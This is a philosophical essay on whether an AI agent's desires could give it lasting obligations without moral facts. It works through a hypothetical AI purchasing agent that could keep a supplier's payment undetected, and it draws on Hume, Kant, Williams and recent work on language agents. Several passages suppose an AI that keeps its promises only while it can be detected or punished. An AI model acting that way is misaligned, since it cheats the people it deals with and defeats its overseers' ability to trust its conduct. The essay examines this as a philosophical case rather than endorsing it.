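# Whether an AI system's desires can give it robust obligations without moral facts

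## What it would mean for an AI's obligations to rest on its desires

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, which make things right or wrong whatever any agent wants, values or agrees to. Other philosophers do without such facts and base an agent's obligations on its own desires or values. They developed their theories with humans in mind, whose desires overlap a good deal and change slowly. An artificial agent might want things that no human wants, and its developers can change what it wants by retraining it. So it is unclear whether an artificial agent could have obligations on such a theory, and whether those obligations would last if its desires, power or circumstances changed.

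A desire, in the broad sense these theories need, is any state that disposes an agent to bring something about, such as a goal, preference or want. Whether AI systems have such states is a separate question, but we will assume for now that some do. An agent has an obligation when it must do something and others may blame it, or make some other legitimate demand on it, if it fails without excuse.

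### The purchasing agent

Suppose an AI purchasing agent that buys parts for a company has promised to pay a supplier on delivery. The parts have arrived, and the agent can now keep the money without being detected. Suppose also that there are three versions of this agent, which differ only in their final goals, the things they want for their own sake. The first wants its operator to profit, the second wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and the third wants those it deals with not to be harmed. Which of them ought to pay?

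If obligations come from desires, a difference in desires could change what each version ought to do. Many people will feel that all three should keep the promise, since all three made it, but that feeling needs an argument to support it.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Suppose version one keeps the money because doing so raises profit. That explains why it kept the money, but not whether anything counted in favour of keeping it. A motivating reason is a reason for which an agent acts. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the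 same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to him is her motivating reason, but it gives her, as Chancellor, no normative reason to introduce the tax.

Obligations are connected to normative reasons, but having a normative reason to do something is much weaker than being obligated to do it. You have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, but you may have a stronger reason to keep quiet if it will embarrass someone. Likewise, version one may have some reason to pay and a stronger reason to keep the money.

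An agent's reasons also depend on whether we go by all the facts or only by what the agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case of Judith Thomson's in which flipping your light switch will, by a freak coincidence, badly burn your neighbour. You ought to leave the switch alone given all the facts, though you may flip it given what you know. To avoid this complication in the supplier case, we will assume that the purchasing agent is right about everything relevant, including that nobody will find out.

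### Hume on ends, and the gap between "is" and "ought"

Desire-based theories descend from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Some reasoning, such as arithmetic, traces relations between ideas, but a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will settle his debts. Other reasoning discovers causes and effects, but we do not care that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. In both cases, a desire supplies the impulse to act and reasoning only directs it. Hume inferred that since reasoning supplies no impulse, it cannot hold one back either, and he concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

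Hume added that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, the fault lies in the judgement, not the passion. He therefore held that someone who would rather see "the destruction of the whole world" than suffer a scratched finger makes no mistake of reasoning. The paperclip version has a goal that rests on no false belief, and it may be excellent at choosing means. If Hume is right, better reasoning would make it better at producing paperclips but would not give it a new goal.

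Hume's argument here is about what moves the will and what reasoning can find fault with. The modern claim that desires explain normative reasons goes further. Hume says the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion that is free of those two errors. Even if reason cannot condemn the wish for paperclips, it does not follow that the wish justifies anything.

The same difficulty has a more general form. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morality move from sentences about what is to ones about what ought to be without explaining how. Philosophers now call this the is–ought gap. No conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from purely descriptive premises, such as that the agent promised, that it wants paperclips and that nobody is watching.

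One attempt to close the gap starts with an agent's goals. If an agent wants a result and only one act will achieve it, then the agent ought, in some sense, to perform that act. Anyone can check such a claim against the facts. But a poisoner whose victim survives can say in the same sense that he ought to have used more poison, so this "ought" needs much more before it resembles a moral one. John Searle made an argument that bears more directly on the supplier. He argued that if "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" is true, it follows that Jones ought to pay, because promising by definition places the promiser under an obligation. If this inference is sound, it applies to all three purchasing agents. But it may show only what the practice of promising requires of its participants, which leaves open why an agent that cares only about paperclips has any reason to comply.

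### Kant's two kinds of imperative

Most of this debate still relies on a distinction that Immanuel Kant drew in *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative presents an act as necessary for some further end that the agent wills. A categorical imperative presents an act as necessary in itself, without reference to any other end. Kant illustrates the hypothetical kind with a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one, which are equally good as instructions because each serves its purpose perfectly.

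Kant's example of a lying promise is close to the purchasing agent's situation. Someone might refrain from a deceitful promise "lest if it become known thou shouldst destroy thy credit". Kant thought that the rule then only looks moral and is really advice about the speaker's interests. Version one might pay its suppliers for this reason, but the reason doesn't apply when a lapse will never become known. More generally, with any hypothetical imperative we can "be free from the precept if we give up the purpose". Kant did think that all dependent rational beings share one purpose, happiness, so that at least advice about prudence could start from a common purpose. The description of the three versions doesn't guarantee that they share any purpose.

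The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that a hypothetical imperative, in Kant's sense, applies to someone who wills an end, which means committing oneself to it and not just desiring it. "If you want pastrami, try the corner deli" is therefore not a hypothetical imperative. On Kant's view, it isn't irrational to fail to pursue something one merely wants. Anyone who bases obligations on desires therefore has to explain why a bare desire should have any authority, and can't take that explanation from Kant.

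In the preface to his *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an older translation of the *Groundwork*, Kant insists that "Thou shalt not lie" applies to all rational beings, not only humans. The rule would therefore apply to an artificial agent too, provided that the agent was a rational being of the relevant kind.

### Five answers

Moral realism gives the shortest answer to the supplier case. If it is a fact that breaking this promise is wrong, all three versions ought to pay, whatever their goals. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a similar view about reasons in general, on which there are facts about what we have reason to do before we start deliberating, and our deliberation has to get them right. They use "realism" broadly enough to include philosophers who reduce such facts to natural ones, which could be facts about somebody's desires.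 Moral realism as defined above is narrower, since its facts hold whatever anyone wants.

On the Humean view of reasons, an agent has a normative reason only because of some desire it has. The fact that keeping the money would raise profit therefore gives version one, which wants profit, a reason to keep the money, but gives version three no reason to do so. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, distinguishes the claim that you have reason to do only what you want from the claim that you have reason to do something only if thinking of it could move you to act. The two often go together, but a thought might be able to move an agent towards something it does not yet want.

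Constructivists think normative truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who already values something. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street think that what follows depends on the particular values an agent starts with, so the paperclip version may have no reason to pay. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think some principles follow from every such standpoint. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, these principles are part of what rational agency is on this view, so anyone who acts is committed to them. If that is right and the principles cover promises, all three versions owe the money and no independent moral fact is needed.

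Obligations might instead come from agreement. Agents who want different things can each do better under common rules than without them, and the obligation to pay would come from rules they accept or would accept. This idea is usually traced to Thomas Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who took moral requirements to be requirements of rationality, in his case principles for satisfying one's own desires. Version two's obligations would then depend on what it stands to gain from the supplier and others like it.

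### Three tests of robustness

These answers differ most in how much change an obligation can survive. In this report, an obligation is robust if it passes three tests, and contingent if it lapses when the desires or circumstances it depends on change.

The desire test is whether the agent would still have to pay if the promise and the delivery were the same but it had different desires. The power test is whether it would still have to pay if its desires were the same but it were too strong for the supplier to retaliate, or if nonpayment could not be detected. The retraining test is whether the promise would still bind the agent if its goals changed before the parts arrived, because its developers retrained it or it modified itself.

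An obligation can pass one test and fail another. The purchasing agent may have a reason to pay its suppliers because it wants them to keep delivering. Versions one and two both need parts, and agents with most other goals would need something from somebody, so this reason survives many changes of desire. But it disappears when non-payment goes unnoticed. On a theory that lets an agent bind its later self, the purchasing agent has to pay only because it wanted the deal when it made it, even if it no longer does. This duty fails the desire test, because it would not exist if the agent had never wanted the deal, but it survives retraining. Retraining also raises a separate difficulty, because it may change a system so thoroughly that one can doubt whether the agent that promised still exists.

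Robust obligations can still have conditions. If the supplier cancels the debt or delivers scrap, the agent may no longer have to pay. This doesn't show that the obligation was contingent, because the deal changed without any change in the agent's desires or power.

This working definition is unrelated to "robust realism", a label for a strong form of moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, uses "robust moral realist" for readings of Kant on which the moral law rests on the objective value of rational nature. An obligation could in principle pass all three tests without resting on any such value.

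### Being bound and reliably complying

An agent can have an obligation and not act on it. Kant held that "ought" applies only to wills that do not always do what they see to be good, and so not to a perfectly good will. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The person still judges that they should go back to work, and their failure to do so does not show that the judgement is false.

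Good conduct is equally poor evidence of an obligation, or of respect for one. Velleman recounts Kant's contrast between two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract customers, while the other would rather cheat and refrains only because cheating is forbidden. Kant doubted that experience could ever settle which motive was at work, since a hidden fear of disgrace could always be the motive for an honest act. A developer who trained a purchasing agent until it paid every invoice would have done something useful but learned very little about whether the agent was obliged to pay.

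On a desire-based theory, however, an agent's reason to act is hard to separate from its disposition to act, because the same desire gives rise to both. Version three will probably pay because of a desire that also gives it a reason to pay. If its developers retrain it to want paperclips, the reason and the behaviour may both disappear. A realist can hold that the retrained agent still owes the money, even while expecting it never to pay.

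## Deciding whether an AI system has desires of its own

If obligations rest on desires, a purchasing agent that wants nothing has no obligation to pay, even if it has promised to. So far we have assumed that the agent wants profit, paperclips or the safety of those it deals with. Whether any AI system wants anything depends partly on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that.

We can compare the purchasing agent with two simpler systems. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Our example learner has learned to steer a warehouse robot to the right shelf.

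Let us say the purchasing agent is a language-model agent. A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, and in a language-model agent, other software lets the model act over time. The Sorbonne Université course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* list the usual parts, including a store of memories, a loop that queries the model repeatedly, a way of turning its text into actions, and often a list of goals that goes into every prompt. The agent's wish for profit or paperclips might be a line in that list.

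Four theories of desire give different verdicts on these systems.

| What a desire is | Thermostat | Reinforcement learner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about | No | Yes, if it predicts the results of its actions | Apparently yes |
| A goal that best explains one's behaviour | No | Arguably yes | Yes within a task, unclear across tasks |
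| A representation that drives reward-based learning | No | Yes, if it represents what earns the reward | Doubtful after training |
| A disposition to take pleasure in something | No | No good evidence | No good evidence |

### Dispositions to act

The most widely held theory connects desire with action. On its simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is close to the broad sense of "desire" we have used so far. It implies that the thermostat desires the room to be at 20 degrees, since it tends to bring the room to that temperature, and that someone who tends to stutter wants to stutter.

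Michael Smith and others therefore define desire partly in terms of belief. On their account, you desire something if you tend to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango might go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where they think they can get one. A thermostat has no such alternatives. If an electrician connected it to the air conditioning by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room.

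The warehouse robot is harder to judge. If it has learned only which way to turn at each spot, it may keep driving into a blocked aisle. If it can predict where each route leads, it can find another way round. Crediting it with beliefs about the warehouse then becomes more natural. The purchasing agent is more flexible still. When its usual supplier runs out of bolts, it can find another supplier, accept a later delivery or suggest a different bolt.

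Even so, the belief version may attribute desires to an agent that doesn't have them. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. He doesn't want to double fault. Similarly, a language-model agent whose notes describe an earlier mistaken order might be more likely to repeat the mistake, because the model continues text in ways that fit what came before.

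A more important worry for obligations is that a state may count as a desire in the broad sense without being the sort of desire that gives anyone a reason. In Warren Quinn's example, Radioman has a state that makes him turn on radios, but he sees no value in having them on. Intuitively, he has no reason to turn on a radio. The paperclip version of the purchasing agent could likewise be in a state that makes it pursue paperclips without seeing any value in them.

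According to the Sorbonne slides, Patrick Butlin uses this case to argue that having a goal is not enough for having a desire, and he adds two conditions. The system must choose its actions by a process whose success depends on whether those actions serve its objectives. The processes that form and change its desires must also tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads a person to give up one of two conflicting aims.

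Butlin tests these conditions on a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, with 25 characters run by a language model. One character, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin accepts that these characters are agents and that they represent their goals explicitly, whereas ordinary reinforcement learners do so only implicitly. But the designers fixed the goals, and when the characters reflected, they drew lessons from their memories without revising those goals. He concludes that they probably have no desires.

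Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini reach the opposite conclusion about the same characters. They think language agents plausibly have desires on almost every leading theory of mind. Unlike an addict's cravings, the agents' goals also guide their reasoning about how to achieve larger objectives.

Butlin's condition about how desires arise seems too strong. Someone might wake from a head injury with a new passion for the piano, rearrange their week around lessons and be upset when the piano breaks. The passion didn't come from a process that tends towards coherence, but they surely want to play. This person differs from Radioman because the passion now connects with the rest of their concerns. A purchasing agent could have that kind of connection even if its desires didn't arise through such a process. But if its interest in paperclips comes only from one line of text, the connection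 may be missing.

### Interpreting behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss interpretationism, on which a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. On this view, a system has both if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires best explain it. Its inner workings don't directly matter to whether it has them.

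We can predict everything a thermostat will do from its wiring diagram, so saying that it wants the room warm adds nothing. But we predict a Go program's moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by inspecting millions of numbers. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, object that such goal-directedness is more apparent than real, because designers specified the objective in advance. An interpretationist can reply that explaining the moves by a desire to win works equally well wherever the objective came from.

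Language-model agents seem to suit interpretationism well. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the state of the code. But the user supplied the goal, and each session typically carries nothing over from earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training from human feedback produces only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the prompt.

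They think instability may be the most serious threat. Slightly rephrasing a request can greatly change a language model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. They offer two possible replies, and each has awkward results for the supplier.

One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday has no interest in the poem another agent wrote for you on Monday. But the purchasing agent promised to pay in one session, and the parts may arrive in another. If these are different agents, the one holding the money did not make the promise. A shared store of memories might connect them closely enough to count as one agent, though a new employee could also read "we promised to pay" in a note and learn about a promise someone else made.

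The other reply is that the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, the three versions of the purchasing agent may all have the same final goal. Each would want to please whoever wrote its instructions, and the paperclip version would care about paperclips only as a means to that.

Studying the inside of a language model may help with these puzzles. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7%. This is good evidence that the model represented the board, but much weaker evidence that it had anything like a desire to win, since a system can represent how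 things are without preferring that they be any particular way.

### Rewards and feelings

According to Timothy Schroeder, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He argues from neuroscientific evidence that a single brain structure, the system that releases dopamine, causes the actions and pleasures we associate with wanting, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning.

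Whether the warehouse robot is the ideal case it appears to be depends on how its reward is produced. If the robot's recognition that it has reached the right shelf produces the reward, its own representation of the shelf drives its learning. If a separate program checks the shelf and sends the robot a number, the representation may belong to that program and not to the robot.

The case for desires is weaker for the purchasing agent than for the robot. Developers often use rewards late in a language model's training, when people or other models rate its answers. But the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while it works. The line about profit in the agent's list of goals may never have driven any reward-based learning. Some language-model agents do evaluate their own attempts and store the lessons, which is closer to what Schroeder has in mind.

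It would be strange if a robot that can only find shelves had desires while an agent that negotiates with suppliers had none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another odd consequence of Schroeder's theory, which is that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or having any tendency to do anything about the weather. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes shows a thing to be quite unlike our ordinary idea of it, but a desire with no connection to action would still be a poor basis for an obligation to act.

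Other philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that cannot act but are pleased by some things and displeased by others, and he thinks they would have desires. *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, seems to assume a theory of this kind when it says that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient". If desires can exist without feelings, the fact that a model isn't sentient doesn't show that it has no desires.

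A reinforcement learner's reward is not good evidence that it feels pleasure. Carolyn Morillo identified pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system, but rats deprived of that system can still enjoy tastes. If the link is doubtful even in rats, it would be rash to infer pleasure from a number that programmers call a "reward". A language model's statement that it is pleased is also weak evidence, because the model learned to produce such statements from human writing.

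Another, more general objection to the pleasure theory is that pleasure often seems to result from getting what we want, and a cause is distinct from its effect. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, adds the case of Thea, who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. She need not feel anything in wanting it. She wants the marker only as a means, but Semler argues that her further desire to share her knowledge need not feel like anything either. If so, the purchasing agent might have desires even if it has no feelings.

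### Stable preferences

Suppose the purchasing agent pays when its instructions list "pay" first and keeps the money when they list "keep" first. It would be hard to say which option it wanted. Anyone who attributes a desire to it based on its behaviour needs some evidence that its choices don't depend on such details.

Decision theory offers a way to look for that evidence. If a minimally rational person makes enough choices between pairs of options, an observer can work out how strongly they prefer each option. An experimenter could offer a language model many such pairs and check whether a model that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The experimenter could then repeat the questions with different wording and the options in a different order.

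Games test something closer to action. Goldstein and Levinstein report a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had language models play the Ultimatum Game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, rejects the split, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer after it had played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers did not change. But ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder after it had played the proposer.

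Goldstein and Levinstein take this behaviour to suggest that the models can use game theory when they deal with other agents. A person who had played both roles might well change their offer too. However, earlier text affects whatever a language model does next, so the offers might have changed only because the earlier text did. It would help to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the players' names, and see whether the offers stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend further research of this sort, on how far a model's strategies change with its prompt. The models in the study are also several generations old.

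Cook and colleagues think that human writing and feedback give language models behavioural tendencies similar to preferences. This suggests that a model's steady choices could instead come from imitating people whose choices are steady. An interpretationist might not care, since an imitation that consistently guides everything an agent does would explain its behaviour as well as a preference would. The difference could matter to someone who thinks that desires are particular inner states.

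Unsteady choices also don't prove that there is no desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parent may be readier to help a child when wide awake than when very sleepy, without wanting the child's welfare any less. We say the desire is the same because the parent keeps returning to the child's welfare in many different situations. The purchasing agent's choices may still express a desire if they vary around a similar pattern. But if they vary only with the wording, there is no obvious reason to pick one of them as what it really wants.

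### Rules, feedback and an ethics of one's own

Even a stable desire might seem to belong to the company that installed it. Machine ethicists distinguish two ways of installing values. In a top-down approach, designers choose moral principles and build a goal around them from the start. They might give a purchasing agent a rule that it must pay on delivery. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns through rewards for good conduct and punishments for bad. A purchasing agent might earn rewards for paying in thousands of simulated deals.

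Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that neither approach is enough to give a system an ethics of its own. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of its programming only carries out its designers' ethics. A military drone that learns in simulation to avoid killing medics has only learned how to earn points. Lu says that a system has its own ethics when three capacities work together and explain its conduct better than outside rules or training alone:

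- Moral reasoning is the capacity to work out which moral principles one should follow, as well as to apply principles that someone else has supplied.
- Moral intentionality is the capacity to intend to do what is right because of principles one has reached by one's own reasoning.
- Moral reflection is the capacity to examine one's moral framework and revise it when it turns out to be inconsistent.

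Lu defines these capacities by what they do, and deliberately leaves out consciousness and human-like feelings and desires. He compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on brute-force search and evaluation functions that people had designed. AlphaGo and its successors found new strategies that professional Go players began to study. Lu thinks this made it reasonable to say that AlphaGo understands Go, even though it makes a move only because it calculates that the move gives it the best chance of winning.

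Lu holds that current language models lack all three capacities. They produce apparent moral judgements by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and he says they cannot derive the principles they should follow. But the way a model produces text doesn't tell us which capacities it has. The Othello model also only predicted the next item in a sequence, yet it came to represent a board it had never been shown. Lu doesn't count AlphaGo's reliance on calculation against it, so he can't consistently dismiss a language model's moral reasoning just because it consists of predictions.

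His argument about reflection has a similar weakness. A drone doesn't show that it can revise its moral framework just by improving in response to rewards, but some systems trained on rewards might still be able to. AlphaGo's successors improved by playing against themselves and learning from the results, and Lu counts the strategies they found this way as evidence of understanding.

Lu may be right about current models for a different reason. A language model can easily write a paragraph that derives a rule about keeping promises, but the rule may not affect what the model does later. To test this, we could ask the purchasing agent to work out when promises bind, show it a case where its answer conflicts with another principle it accepts, and let it revise its view. We could then see whether it pays the supplier next week, under a differently worded prompt, when nobody is checking. If slight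 changes of prompt can undo its conclusions, it doesn't have much of an ethical standpoint, even if its original reasoning was good.

Lu's conditions also differ from what a desire-based theory requires. The paperclip version could want paperclips and have no moral views. It would then fail Lu's conditions but still have reasons to make paperclips. Another system might intend to keep its promises because of principles it had worked out, without anything like a human craving to keep them. Lu, who separates intentions from desires, would say that this system had an ethics of its own. In our broad sense of "desire", its intention would also be a desire, since it disposes the system to keep its promises.

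### What makes a desire one's own

Humans don't choose most of their desires either. Parents, advertising and evolution affect what people want, and a child whose parents taught her to be honest can still be honest in her own right. So the purchasing agent's desire for profit could be its own even though a developer caused it.

But some systems clearly have no desires of their own. According to the Sorbonne slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a marionette. It could move exactly as a person does, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about what it will do explain each movement. They propose that something has a mind only if nobody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. Language agents meet this condition because their designers usually have no beliefs about the particular things the agents will say or do. The purchasing agent's developers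 may have wanted it to pursue profit, but they never thought about this supplier or these bolts.

Formosa and colleagues require much more. They follow philosophers who think that autonomous people act on values that are their own and not the product of manipulation or oppression. Such people can also reflect critically on their values and see themselves as entitled to set their own ends. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise.

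The comparison is apt in one respect, since oppression and training can both shape second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether we have such desires. A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke is in conflict with himself, while a contented smoker is not. But someone whom oppression has made servile may be glad to be so. A developer could likewise train the purchasing agent both to want profit and to approve of wanting it, and its approval would then show very little about whether the desire is its own.

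Podschwadek (2017) argues in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* that an agent deserves moral praise only if it follows moral rules because it endorses them, not because it fears punishment or because someone hardwired them into it. He points out that an agent that can endorse a rule can also reject it, which developers may not like. If the purchasing agent keeps its promises because it has judged that promises matter, it might judge next year that they don't. An agent that could never conclude this would be more reliable, but on Podschwadek's view it would deserve no praise for keeping its promises.

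Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, doubts that designed systems can usually be autonomous, though he allows that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents. He thinks letting artificial agents evolve is more promising. It isn't obvious why evolution should be better for autonomy than design, since evolved agents have no say in the values natural selection gives them either. One difference is that a designer can intend a particular result, as a manipulator does, and evolution can't.

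These authors disagree partly because they use the concept of ownership for different purposes. On the Humean view, an agent's reasons must come from its own desires. It seems enough for this that the agent is not a marionette and that the desire is connected with its other desires. A person with a strict upbringing has reason to pursue what they want, even if they have never questioned it. Blame plausibly requires more. If the purchasing agent could never question its devotion to profit, the supplier might do better to complain to the people who trained it.

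### Whether moral agency needs consciousness

Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which is roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A purchasing agent with desires of its own might still not be a moral agent if moral agency requires consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. Formosa and colleagues describe a standard view, due to Kenneth Himma, that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise what morality requires, and that both abilities depend on consciousness.

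Semler argues that a system could have the relevant abilities without consciousness. It could act intentionally, since many beliefs, desires and intentions have no particular feel. It could have moral concepts, such as the concept of a promise, even if it had never felt committed to a promise or suffered from a broken one. If a shortcut would injure a bystander, the system could treat the injury as a reason against the shortcut and change its route. It could also explain why the shortcut would be wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

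Carissa Véliz disagrees. As Semler reports her view, moral agents must feel the pull of moral reasons. They needn't have felt every kind of pain, but they can't be competent moral agents without some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler replies that we often understand wrongs we haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what octopus pain is like.

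These examples don't fully answer the objection, because everyone in them has felt some kind of pain. Véliz can say that a person uses their own experience, however limited, to grasp why suffering matters. Semler admits that nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. In her best argument, she imagines a being that behaves just like a human but has no experiences. It has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can say why, and offers compensation. She challenges her opponents to say what part of moral understanding a feeling would add.

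Gudmunsen argues from how people use the concept of moral agency. We seem able to tell which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious, so he infers that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. This inference is less convincing because, as he recognises, a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. People could tell gold from most other metals long before anyone knew about atoms, but gold still had to consist of a certain kind of atom.

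The strongest case for requiring consciousness may come from blame. Some philosophers give emotions a central role in responsibility, and Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade them. If part of the point of blaming someone is to make them feel guilty, it would be pointless to blame an agent that cannot feel anything. But an obligation can also support other kinds of demands. The supplier could ask the purchasing agent to hand over the money, explain the delay and cover the cost of the late payment, none of which requires it to feel sorry.

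## Deriving reasons for acting from desires

Suppose the purchasing agent does have desires of its own. Its parts have arrived, it still holds the money, and we want to know whether any of its desires gives it a reason to pay the supplier. The simplest rule is that agents have reason to do whatever gets them something they want. Philosophers who accept roughly this rule disagree about which desires count and about when an act serves a desire.

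### What sound deliberation could reach

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the person has some motive that the act would serve, whereas on the external interpretation it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams defends a version of the internal interpretation and doubts that any external claim is true.

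Williams thinks that a desire gives you no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if you are wrong to think that the act would help to satisfy it. Imagine a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, but it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol. You can also have a reason that you don't know about. If the firm next door is giving away steel wire, the paperclip version of the purchasing agent has a reason to call there, even if it hasn't heard about the offer.

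On Williams's view, an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from its existing motives could lead it to do so. Deliberation here includes more than finding means to ends. You might work out how to fit two plans into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to you, or think of what would make an evening entertaining. You might also imagine an outcome vividly and stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. The motives you deliberate from include loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects, and they needn't be selfish.

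Version three of the purchasing agent wants those it deals with not to be harmed, but it may never have thought of a missed payment as a harm. If it imagines the supplier struggling to pay its staff, it may realize that it has a reason to pay. The paperclip version can imagine the same scene in as much detail, but it has no reason to pay unless paying helps it make paperclips.

Williams admits that we can rarely be sure that someone lacks a motive altogether. If a man needs medicine but persistently denies any interest in his health, we may still say that he has a reason to take it, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. That assumption is usually sensible for a human but less so for an artificial agent, which needn't share the wants that nearly all humans have.

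When people say there is a reason for us to do something, they often seem to ignore our motives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection on what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this, because they mean that there is a reason for him to join whatever his motives are.

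Williams objects that a reason for acting must be something that could explain why somebody acted. If the family's claim is true, it was already true when Owen had no inclination to enlist, so its truth alone can't explain his enlisting. He might enlist because he comes to believe that family honour is a reason to, but then he has acquired a motive, and the internal interpretation can explain his reason. A defender of external reasons therefore has to say that Owen could reach the new motive by deliberating correctly, whatever he cared about before. Williams thinks this leaves Owen no motives to deliberate from. If the new motive follows from his old ones, he already had an internal reason, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why the change would count as good reasoning.

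Williams's argument does not rule out external reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on the usual reading it assumes that nothing can be a reason for you unless it could motivate you, which some defenders of external reasons deny. It also assumes that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Korsgaard accepts that reasons must be able to motivate a rational agent but denies that this makes them depend on the agent's desires. Defenders of external reasons do still have to explain what correct deliberation is if it doesn't start from what the agent already cares about.

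### Schroeder's definition of a reason

Williams gives a condition that reasons must meet, while Mark Schroeder (not the Timothy Schroeder who connects desire with reward) tries to say what a reason is. Schroeder's *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010) summarises the theory with an example. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, and both have been invited to a party. That people will be dancing there gives Ronnie a reason to go but gives Bradley none, and the only difference we know of between them is what they like. Schroeder proposes that every reason anyone has is explained in the same way as Ronnie's.

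His definition, which McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, quotes from the book, has two parts. A fact is a reason for an agent to do something when

- the agent desires some outcome, and
- the fact is part of what explains why the act would promote that outcome.

In *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, Bedke applies this to the party. The fact that there will be dancing partly explains why Ronnie is more likely to dance if he goes, but it doesn't explain why going would promote anything Bradley wants.

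On this account, Ronnie's reason to go to the party is that there will be dancing. His desire to dance is only a background condition that must hold for that fact to count as a reason. Similarly, version three's reason to pay is that the supplier will otherwise lose money. It must desire not to harm the supplier to have this reason, but it can keep its attention on the supplier rather than on that desire.

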